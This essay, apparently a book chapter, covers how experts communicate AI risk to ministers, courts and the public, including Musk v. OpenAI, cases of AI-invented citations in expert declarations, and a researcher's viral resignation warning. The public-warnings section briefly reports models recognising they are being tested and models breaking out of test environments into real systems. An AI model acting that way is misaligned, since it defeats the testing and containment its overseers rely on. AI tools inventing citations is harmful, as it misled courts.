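1. State the finding, and keep what people have observed apart from what they infer. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make a biological weapon. That someone will use a downloaded model to cause a pandemic is an inference.
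2. Say how strong the evidence is in a separate sentence, with a number if there is a defensible one. The UN panel considers the actual extent of this risk poorly understood, and the minister should hear that straight after the finding.
3. Name a well-qualified person who disagrees, and give their reasons in words they would accept. "Some scientists disagree" tells the minister nothing, whereas a name lets the minister telephone them.
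4. Set out the options, including doing nothing and any that you dislike. Explain who would bear the cost of each and whether the government could reverse it. Developers in poorer countries have adapted open models to predict crop yields and read medical scans, so a ban would also harm people who have no vote in the minister's country.
5. Give your own recommendation last, say that it is yours, and explain the value judgement behind it. If you would choose something stronger or weaker in a different political climate, say that too.
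6. Say who pays you, including grants, shares and any job you hope to get. This does not remove a bias, but it lets the minister seek a second opinion from someone with different interests.
7. Offer the same briefing to the opposition and the smaller parties, and answer their questions just as fully. A government's own adviser may need permission for this, but an independent expert does not. Experts who brief only the party they agree with will look like that party's advocates, and the next government may ignore their warning for that reason.

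## Giving evidence to lawyers and courts

A judge has to settle a dispute between two parties using the evidence they bring, and may have no power over the danger that worries the expert, whereas a minister can ask an adviser about anything. Most experts who appear in court are witnesses, though some have been defendants, including the scientists who gave advice before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

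The law also determines which question the court decides. If a jury must decide whether a company broke a promise to a donor, the judge will stop a witness who wants to discuss whether the company's product is dangerous. Witnesses testify under oath, and the other side's lawyer cross-examines them to expose weaknesses in their testimony. This tests an expert's claims more rigorously than most ministers could. But lawyers choose the questions, so experts may not get to state their caveats aloud and should include them in their written report.

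### Consulting and testifying

One side usually chooses and pays the expert. A consulting expert helps the lawyers privately, while a testifying expert gives an opinion to the court. In American federal courts, the other side can find out what a consulting expert knows or thinks only in exceptional circumstances, such as when the expert tested a system that has since changed, so nobody can repeat the test.

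An expert hired to testify must hand over a signed report containing every opinion they will give, their reasons, and the facts or data they considered. They must also list their publications from the past ten years, the cases in which they testified in the past four, and their pay. The rules protect drafts and most messages between expert and lawyer from disclosure, except messages about pay and those in which the lawyer supplied facts or assumptions that the expert used. Lawyers sometimes ask a consultant to testify later, so consultants should assume the other side may eventually read their notes.

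In England and Wales, experts in civil cases have a duty to help the court, which overrides any obligation to whoever instructs or pays them. They must consider facts that count against their opinion, and summarise the range of views where experts disagree. The court can order the two sides' experts to meet and record what they agree on, or have both sides share one expert. American federal rules contain no such overriding duty. An American expert on AI risk can still describe the range of opinion in a report, and the jury would be better informed.

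### What a judge will admit

Before an American jury hears an expert, the judge decides whether the evidence is good enough. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as amended in December 2023, the party offering a qualified expert must show that each of these is more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the jury or judge understand the evidence or decide a fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
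3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The amendment made the burden of proof explicit because some judges had been letting juries weigh doubts about an expert's methods. It also reworded the fourth requirement to discourage experts from claiming more than their methods support.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the US Supreme Court suggested factors judges might consider when assessing whether expert testimony is reliable. These include whether the theory has been tested and peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards govern its use, and whether other specialists generally accept it. Judges may weigh these factors differently depending on the kind of expertise.

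A forecast of human extinction does badly on most of the criteria courts use to assess expert evidence, since nobody can test it or measure its error rate. A narrower finding can do much better. Suppose a researcher sends a model 500 randomly chosen dangerous requests and the model complies with 60. The compliance rate is 12%, with a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points, and the other side's expert can repeat the test. This result might settle whether a company's safeguards worked as advertised, though it would not show how likely a catastrophe is.

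### A small chance of an enormous harm

In most civil cases, claimants must prove their case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. A claim that a catastrophe will happen fails that test if the chance is only 5%, however many people it would kill. But a claimant can still prove that the risk exists. If an expert is 80% sure that releasing a model would add at least one in a thousand to the chance of a deadly pandemic, a court could find that the release carries that risk. The expert should state the two figures separately, or a lawyer may treat "one in a thousand" as the strength of the evidence.

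Negligence law can take small risks into account. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. If a $5 million safeguard would remove a one-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $10 million, so a company that omits the safeguard is negligent under Hand's test. However, nobody can claim damages until the disaster has injured someone, and the claimant must then prove that the company's negligence more likely than not caused the injury. If terrorists used the company's model to make a weapon, and there is a 40% chance that they would have failed without it, the victims will usually recover nothing from the company, whereas at 60% they could recover in full.

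Failure-to-warn claims can succeed even when the risk was tiny. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man was paralysed after taking a polio vaccine that caused the disease in roughly one in a million people. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer should have ensured that people heard about the risk, because an adult could reasonably have declined the vaccine. This reasoning resembles the argument from consent, though here too a court considered it only after the injury.

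A court can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before any harm occurs. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. Courts differ over how strictly to read "likely". In 2011 one appeals court accepted a non-trivial chance that Asian carp would invade Lake Michigan, but it refused the injunction because government agencies were already trying to keep the fish out.

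Courts may refuse to hear lawsuits from people who fear an unprecedented disaster. When Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, an appeals court held in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle him to sue. An expert who wants to prevent a catastrophe will therefore often do better to approach a regulator, which may have the power to act on a risk before it hurts anyone.

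### Stuart Russell's evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

In spring 2026 a California jury nearly heard expert evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the case, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable mission by pursuing profit. His lawyers hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for almost fifty years.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Russell's four opinions. She allowed him to say that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks without further work on controlling it, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite those risks. OpenAI objected that the last opinion rested on Russell's say-so. She replied that his experience was a sufficient basis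 and that he had also cited evidence of massive private investment.

The judge excluded the fourth opinion, that unaddressed risks could become "potentially catastrophic". Russell's report cited probabilities of human extinction. According to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said at a hearing in March that Russell had put the risk at 1% to 3% a year over ten years, which would add up to between 10% and 26%. Musk's lawyers said they had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that the risk existed, and confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his own. The judge ruled that an expert cannot simply pass on other people's untested statements. She also found that the risk of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighed the figures' value as evidence. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that jurors might start to worry about their own families.

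Musk's lawyers tried again during the trial, and the judge refused again. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told them, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported that she added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

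Russell told the jury about discrimination, job losses, misinformation and chatbot users who develop psychosis. He also warned that the first company to reach human-level AI would gain a growing lead over the others. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* pointed out that this did not by itself show that OpenAI had broken a commitment.

After two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict is therefore not evidence of how persuasive Russell was. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested.

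The judge was right to exclude other people's probability estimates, since nobody could have cross-examined the people who made them. An expert with a defensible estimate of their own might have overcome that objection, though probably not the objection about prejudice in a case about a charity. But the result was odd, because Musk himself told the jury that AI could kill everyone. The jurors therefore heard about extinction from a party to the case rather than from the scientist whom OpenAI could have questioned about it.

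Russell could not have corrected this from the witness stand. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed the judge to strike a witness's entire testimony for ignoring her rulings. An expert in this position can still put the full opinion in the written report and discuss it publicly once the court's rules allow. An expert who thinks the permitted evidence would mislead the jury should decline to testify.

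### Kohls v. Ellison

In Minnesota, an expert lost a judge's trust because of his footnotes. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, argued in 2024 that the state's ban on certain election deepfakes violated free speech. They asked for a preliminary injunction against enforcement of the ban while the case continued. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, opposed the injunction with declarations from Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation.

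Hancock cited a study called "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior". Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025) recounts that the plaintiffs looked for the study and found that it did not exist. Hancock then admitted that he had cited two non-existent articles and given the wrong authors for a third. He had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration and did not notice that it had invented the citations. He said he had edited the AI-generated text extensively, a claim that the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) called self-refuting.

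Ellison asked to file a corrected version of Hancock's declaration. Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to consider one in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, issued on 10 January 2025. She accepted that Hancock was qualified, that the errors were unintentional and that his claims might be accurate, and she did not fault him for using AI in research. But she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". He had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and he had skipped the software check he normally runs on citations in academic articles.

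She excluded Hancock's evidence even though she applied a looser standard than she would have at trial. She allowed West's declaration. The plaintiffs had called it too general, but she ruled that an expert may educate a court on general principles. They also claimed it contradicted a book West had published in 2020. She found they had quoted the book selectively, and that his opinion could reasonably have changed in four years.

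Provinzino also addressed the lawyers, who must make reasonable inquiries before they file anything. She suggested lawyers may now have to ask witnesses "whether they have used AI in drafting their declarations" and how they checked the results.

The state won at this stage without Hancock's evidence. Provinzino refused the injunction, and on 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld her decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasons. The court held that Kohls could not challenge the law because it did not cover his videos, which he labelled as parody. Franson could challenge it, but she had waited sixteen months without a good explanation. The court did not decide whether the ban was constitutional. It later refused to rehear the appeal, according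 to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a running history of the case.

Another federal court was more lenient. In a decision quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), it admitted a report by an expert named Sawyer even though an AI tool had invented some of its citations, because his opinions otherwise came from a reliable method. The court thought that cross-examination, and perhaps an order to pay costs, would be enough. The two decisions are less at odds than they seem, because Hancock was mainly summarising research for the judge, so his citations were much of what he had to offer. When an expert has measured something, a false citation casts doubt on their care, but others can still check the measurement.

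### One paragraph struck, and a whole case lost

In May 2025 an invented citation appeared in music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics. Anthropic's expert, Ms Chen, had filed a declaration about how many chatbot conversations to sample. Fortune (2025) reported that an associate at Anthropic's law firm explained that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had supplied a false title and authors for one source when the lawyers used it for formatting.

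Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the citation error in an expert's declaration "a plain and simple AI hallucination" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025). She distinguished the case from *Kohls* and struck only one paragraph because the article was real and the link to it worked, but she still counted the mistake against the credibility of the whole declaration. Experts therefore need to check the version the lawyers are about to file, as well as their own draft.

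In *LeDoux v. Outliers*, a case in Washington State, an Army nurse claimed that supplements tainted with amphetamines had made her fail a drug test and ruined her career. Kim (2026), a lawyer writing on a blog for defence attorneys, describes a February ruling in which the court noticed that two of the nurse's expert reports contained the same false citations. The judge said this suggested that the nurse's lawyer might have been involved enough in the drafting to endanger the experts' independence. The nurse's lawyer later admitted that she had helped prepare the reports and that two AI tools had generated the citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations*.

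In August 2026 the court excluded another of the nurse's experts under Rule 702 for the same reason. Without him she did not have enough evidence for a trial, so the court dismissed her claims for good. The lawyer had to pay $3,000 in sanctions (Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026)), far less than the client lost through errors she had probably never seen.

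### Half the findings, and who pays for them

Lawyers may properly ask an expert to answer a narrow question, but not to give an answer that the expert's other findings contradict. Requests to report only the tests that helped the lawyer's case fall between these and are harder to judge.

Before suing Anthropic over song lyrics, the publishers investigated whether Claude would reproduce them. They handed over only the 4,659 exchanges they relied on. Anthropic argued that the publishers might have needed hundreds of failed attempts to get the successful ones. Judge van Keulen refused to order the publishers to release the rest, because the prompts revealed their lawyers' thinking and the request was too broad, but she left room for narrower requests.

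That ruling covered what lawyers must disclose, and an expert should hold themselves to a higher standard. If 5,000 harmful answers came from 5,100 attempts, the model failed 98% of the time, but if they came from 500,000 attempts, it failed only 1% of the time. An expert who has seen only the 5,000 answers can say that such answers are possible, but should refuse to say how easily the model gives them.

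Lawyers rarely need to corrupt an expert, because they can hire one who already agrees with them. If 90 of 100 specialists hold one view and ten hold another, each side can find an honest expert, and the jury hears one expert for each view. Experts can reduce this distortion by saying how common their view is. Russell charged $5,000 an hour, according to ABC News, but a high fee does not show that an expert is insincere. Fees that depend on winning would add a direct incentive to exaggerate, and American and English professional rules generally forbid them for expert witnesses.

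### Evidence that the public never sees

Litigation can force a company to produce internal safety documents that outside researchers could not otherwise obtain, but a judge often issues a protective order limiting who may read the documents and how they may be used. Companies tend to claim more secrecy than they need. In the lyrics case, Anthropic had marked 9,418 exchanges with Claude, some usage statistics and two training datasets for the lawyers' eyes only. Van Keulen found a blanket restriction unjustified. She relaxed it for the exchanges and the less detailed statistics but kept it for the datasets and the detailed query counts.

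An expert who finds evidence of danger in documents covered by a protective order cannot simply publish it. David Egilman, a physician, was an expert for patients suing Eli Lilly over Zyprexa, an antipsychotic drug. In 2006 he gave confidential Lilly documents about the drug's links to weight gain and diabetes to a lawyer in Alaska who had subpoenaed him in a different case. The lawyer passed them to the New York Times. The judge found that Egilman and the lawyer had conspired to evade the protective order. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000 to settle its claims against him.

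The public had a strong interest in those documents, and Egilman had a strong duty to warn patients. But he had promised to keep the documents secret, and he could first have pressed the judge for permission to release them. Breaking a court order is harder to justify while a judge can still lift it, and it makes companies fight harder to keep documents from the next expert. If the judge refuses and many lives are at stake, the expert faces the same choice as an employee bound to secrecy, but also risks being punished for contempt of court.

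Settlements can hide evidence for longer. The company pays, the parties agree to return or destroy the documents, and the danger may continue for everyone who did not sue. A client who needs money for medical treatment may reasonably accept such terms, and an expert has no right to veto them. A 1990 Florida law bars courts from concealing information about public hazards, but many places have no equivalent. The best time to protect the public's interest is therefore before the expert sees anything confidential.

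### A checklist for a researcher whom a litigator approaches

1. Ask what the court has to decide. If your expertise concerns AI risk in general and the case is about a contract, you may be there mainly to alarm the jury.
2. Tell the lawyer about your grants, shares and past work for either side. Reread what you have published, because the other side will.
3. Agree in writing whether you will consult or testify, and whether the work will stop you from publishing or advising others. Lawyers sometimes hire an expert mainly to keep them from the other side.
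4. Charge for your time and never for the result. Choose a rate that you would be comfortable hearing a hostile lawyer read aloud.
5. Ask for all the relevant data, including failed tests, and say in your report if you did not get them.
6. Read the protective order before you sign it. Ask the lawyers to seek a term that lets you report a serious danger to a regulator, and find out what would happen to the documents after a settlement.
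7. Settle how you may use AI. Brewster, in *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, suggests putting this in the contract. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, advise experts to keep their prompts and the model's outputs. They cite a New York case in which an expert had checked his calculations with a chatbot but could not remember what he had asked it.
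8. Write the opinions yourself, and open every source you cite. Give a probability only if you are prepared to defend it as your own.
9. If you find a mistake, tell the lawyer at once and insist on a correction. If the lawyer refuses, get independent legal advice before you testify. In England you can also ask the court itself for directions.

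## Warning the public

A judge can exclude weak expert evidence before a jury hears it, and a lawyer can cross-examine the witness. The public has neither protection. People often have to judge a warning from a few sentences copied from social media, and they can seldom question the expert. One such warning received more than 100 million views in September 2026.

### What Coxon and Hubinger said

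Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He added that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted their fear in private.

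Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes him admitting that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees tended to worry more.

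Coxon offered little evidence. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that AI models' awareness of being tested had become "just a daily fact" of the work, and he pointed to recent cyber incidents at AI companies. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

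Politicians responded within two days. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, found the thread "highly concerning". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind the same legislation. Most of these politicians seem to have used the post to support something they already wanted. Representative Ted Lieu, for example, called it "exhibit number 739" in the case for passing an existing bill.

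### What a listener could learn and do

Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon's post was vague, offered no proof and gave the public and regulators nothing specific to act on. The journalist Taylor Lorenz called it "vagueposting" and expected it to produce terrible policy. Another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, pointed out that Coxon had revealed nothing new about how either company behaves.

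Much of this is fair, but a listener could do more with some of the claims than with others.

| Claim | What a listener could do with it |
|---|---|
| People who build AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Coxon) | Compare it with what other employees say, and with surveys |
| The chance of extinction within a decade is over 10% (Hubinger) | Compare it with other estimates, but not examine the reasoning, because he gave almost none |
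| Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Hubinger) | Ask Anthropic to publish whatever plan it has |
| Models know when developers are testing them (Coxon) | Look for published tests, and trust reassuring results less |
| Preventing a global race may take a temporary ban on improving models (Coxon) | Support or oppose such a ban |

Hubinger's claim about the missing plan is the most useful one. He runs the relevant department, so he should know, and the admission embarrasses his employer, Anthropic. Anthropic could refute the claim by producing a plan. Yet the 10% figure got at least as much attention, as Hansen's 99% figure did in 1988.

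Forlini's complaint that Coxon proposed nothing is too harsh. A Turkish translation of the thread, in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, includes Coxon's hope that American companies could agree on a pace. He thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made such an agreement more feasible. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* also reports that he suggested a temporary ban. But he did not say who would enforce the ban or what would end it, and he addressed his direct appeal to other AI researchers. The thread would have offered very little guidance to an arts reporter who asked Forlini what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse."

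The computer scientist Cal Newport wanted the warnings to name a kind of system. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the real worry is AI agents that have hacking tools, few restrictions and no human supervision for days at a time. He says companies could stop building those and lose almost no revenue. Legislators can use this sort of detail, but Newport may have described a different danger from the one Hubinger had in mind. Hubinger said that current models pose a relatively low risk and that he feared future systems able to improve themselves, whereas Newport doubts that such agents could ever become superintelligent on their own. Newport also writes that the Anthropic researchers "declared that they have no interest in stopping", but neither of them said this in the posts he quotes.

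Listeners could easily confuse the dates too. Coxon meant roughly 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Axios merged them when it reported that three researchers had warned AI "could destroy humans this decade".

An expert's estimate of the probability of catastrophe means different things to different people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outside, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety saying that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Whether or not such figures deserve any weight, an expert who means "I am very unsure, and I can't rule this out" should say so beside the number.

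### Why a rational audience may ignore a sincere warning

People sometimes ignore experts out of ignorance or wishful thinking, but they can also have a good reason. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, explain that reason with a game-theoretic model, using climate change as their main example. Colo (2022), in *Cassandra's Curse*, used an earlier version of the model to explain why the public fails to respond to forecasts of rare disasters.

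Many people each do something, such as burning fuel, that benefits them but adds to a harm they all share. An expert knows how severe the harm is, cares about everyone's total welfare, and sends a message that nobody can check.

Suppose there are 100 people, and each unit of fuel used does every one of them 1 point of harm if the effect is mild and 5 if it is severe. A selfish person counts only the harm to themselves. The expert counts the harm to all 100, so even in the mild case the expert would like people to act as though each unit did them 100 points of harm. No message can raise their estimate above 5, but the expert still prefers an estimate of 5 to one of 1. The expert therefore gains by saying "severe" whatever the truth is, and because people realise this, they learn nothing from the message.

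With only two people the result can be different. In the mild case the expert wants them to behave as though a unit cost 2, and frightening them into acting as though it cost 5 might make them give up too much. The expert then has a reason to say "mild" when the harm is mild, which makes "severe" worth listening to. In general, if φ(*a*) is the cost to each person in the mildest case, φ(*b*) the cost in the worst, and *n* the number of people, communication is bound to fail when

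*n* ≥ φ(*b*)/φ(*a*).

In the example *n* is 100 and the ratio is 5.

Colo and Pommey believe that experts, including climate scientists, are in practice telling the truth, and that people discount what they say because they can see why someone in that position might exaggerate. The model leaves out things that help in real life. Experts have reputations to protect, and several experts who speak separately can reveal more than one body that speaks for them all.

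The game fits some requests better than others. If an expert asks people to stop using chatbots, each person who stops bears the whole burden of stopping but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so people have reason to suspect the expert of exaggerating. Under a law that binds everybody, each person who accepts the limit also gains from everyone else's restraint, so the listener's interests are much closer to what the expert wants. If this is right, a warning that asks for a common rule should be easier to believe than one that asks for individual sacrifice, and Coxon was sensible to talk about agreements between companies.

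### What Coxon gave up

Senders in Colo and Pommey's game give up nothing by sending a message. A warning becomes more credible if the speaker gives up something for it that an insincere person would not. Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his equity was due to vest. The company was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

Giving up equity to issue a warning is evidence of sincerity, which matters because many people took the warnings for marketing. Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about danger to make their products seem all-powerful, and some think the companies want regulation that smaller rivals could not afford. Suppose a listener thinks an employee who issues a warning is equally likely to believe it or to be promoting the company. If 20% of sincere employees would give up their equity to speak,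 but only 2% of promoters would, learning that the employee has done so raises the odds that the employee is sincere to 10 to 1, or about 91%.

Coxon's sacrifice is evidence of what he believes, but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have made far greater sacrifices for false beliefs. It is imperfect evidence even of his beliefs, because he kept his equity in OpenAI and suddenly became famous. Hubinger and Marks gave up less, since they kept their jobs. Still, telling future investors that a company has no plan for controlling its product is unlikely to help it sell shares.

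Experts should not have to ruin themselves to be believed. Protecting employees who speak out is right, but it makes speaking out a slightly weaker sign of sincerity because they risk less by doing it. Evidence that outsiders can check would help more, because listeners would not have to guess at the speaker's motives.

### Why repetition is not evidence

Coxon's message was hardly new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with earlier resignations. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was in peril, reached about a million. Coxon's audience was over a hundred times larger than Sharma's, but the difference in their evidence was not nearly as large.

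Lichtenberg thinks people were ready to listen because they were already angry about AI for other reasons. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and The Economist/YouGov each found that at least 71% opposed a data centre in their area. These polls help to explain the public's readiness to listen, but they don't measure how many people believe that AI might cause extinction. Sanders said that a recent poll showed Americans "overwhelmingly want to ban" superintelligence, but International Business Times quotes no figure from him.

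The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when a belief spreads because people keep hearing it. Each repetition makes the claim seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. The claim may be true, but people can no longer judge whether it is from its popularity.

Suppose a listener starts at even odds that a danger is real, and thinks an informed witness is three times as likely to raise the alarm if it is real as if it is not. One witness moves the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and a second who reached the same view independently moves them to 9 to 1, or 90%. If a million people repost the first witness's warning, the odds are still 3 to 1. Testimony from Hubinger and Marks is stronger evidence than reposts because they have seen Anthropic's models for themselves, but weaker than testimony from independent witnesses because they share an employer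 and much of the same evidence, and probably discuss the subject with each other.

An expert can help by saying where a belief came from. "I ran the tests" and "everyone I work with is worried" are both informative, but a listener who hears the second from 20 colleagues should not count it as 20 independent pieces of evidence, because they may be reporting one another's worry.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

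Some critics think that even sincere warnings about extinction do damage, because they draw attention away from the harm AI already causes. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that people give existential risk too much weight because it makes good headlines, at the expense of questions like who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it. They also see a conflict of interest when technology leaders, who profit from AI, dominate the ethical debate about it. They still want people to consider extinction, but alongside other urgent problems.

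Researchers can partly test whether these warnings distract people. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

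The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, people who read the headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The only result that favours the critics came from the second study, where readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not reappear in the third and largest study. Participants in every group of the third study also thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

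The simplest version of the objection, that worrying about one risk leaves people less able to worry about another, therefore looks wrong. Price had asked why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, and most of these participants apparently did. But they answered questions just after reading a few headlines, which is very different from following months of news coverage. *Nature*'s editors and other critics may also be thinking of institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence and points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. A Senate committee with time for only one hearing has to choose which kind of risk to cover. Experts who warn about extinction can reduce the conflict by backing measures that also help with present harms, such as mandatory incident reporting.

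### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often leave out their doubts because they expect that admitting them would reduce the audience's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether it does, in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some people read only a figure, for example that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

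Across the online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while adding the vague words lowered it by 0.55. The range had no measurable effect on trust in the people behind the number, but the words lowered that trust by 0.21. On the BBC site, a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around an unemployment rate of 3.9% had no significant effect on either kind of trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, later found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people, whose trust fell slightly for the number but not for its source.

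An expert who is unsure should give a range where one exists, because saying "there is some uncertainty" reduces trust more and is less informative. A small loss of trust in the number is acceptable, since readers ought to rely less on a figure they know is uncertain.

These experiments dealt with facts about the present and mostly with narrow ranges, though, so their results may not hold for a warning about AI, where the range might be "somewhere between 0.4% and 20%" and the subject is people's own death. People may not notice how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of a range in one experiment, readers did not see the number as significantly more uncertain. An expert with a very wide range should therefore point out that it is wide.

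### Panic and hopelessness

Officials who withhold bad news often say they want to prevent panic. Since the 1950s, sociologists have studied how people behave in fires, earthquakes and bombings, and have found that mass panic is rare. People more often help strangers, or delay because they refuse to believe anything is wrong. Those studies concern sudden physical danger, so they are only indirect evidence about a threat that may develop over years. Axios wrote that "an online panic erupted" after Coxon's post, but it described people arguing about probabilities and asking why anyone was building the technology.

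Hopelessness may be the more serious problem. *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) examines how to talk about biological disasters that could threaten humanity as a whole. For the study, researchers at Johns Hopkins University interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries, and then 20 people who had been involved in early warnings about nuclear winter, bioterrorism and climate change. Many of the 44 experts thought that raising the alarm without offering a solution would make people stop listening. One said that even a bad solution was useful because it started a discussion.

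Warnings about nuclear winter had mixed results. One interviewee recalled that delegates at the United Nations in 1989 were chilled to learn that a war between the superpowers could ruin countries that took no part in it. Another thought the public responded more strongly to the prospect of cities like Boston and New York being bombed than to a change in the planet's climate, which seemed abstract.

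Schoch-Spana and colleagues report experts' opinions about what persuades people, but they did not test any messages on an audience. Some of the advice is easy to accept anyway, such as giving people a specific action and explaining why it helps, or pointing out that preparing for a terrible pandemic also helps with ordinary outbreaks. The advice to avoid extreme scenarios and rely on moderate ones is more troubling. An expert who thinks the extreme case is the main danger, but describes a milder one because people receive it better, misleads them about the reason for the warning. One interviewee also raised the practical objection that nobody will fund work on catastrophic risks if experts make them sound routine.

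### John's case against openness

The philosopher Stephen John argued in a 2018 paper that openness can mislead people. Many people have a false picture of how science works. They may imagine, for example, that good scientists never disagree or make judgement calls. When they see real science, with its arguments and shortcuts, they conclude that something has gone wrong and stop trusting claims that deserve their trust.

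John's main example is the 2009 release of hacked emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. Outsiders read a remark about a "trick" to "hide the decline" as a confession of fraud, although the scientists were discussing how to present data on a graph. Many readers came away with a less accurate view of the science, even though they had more information.

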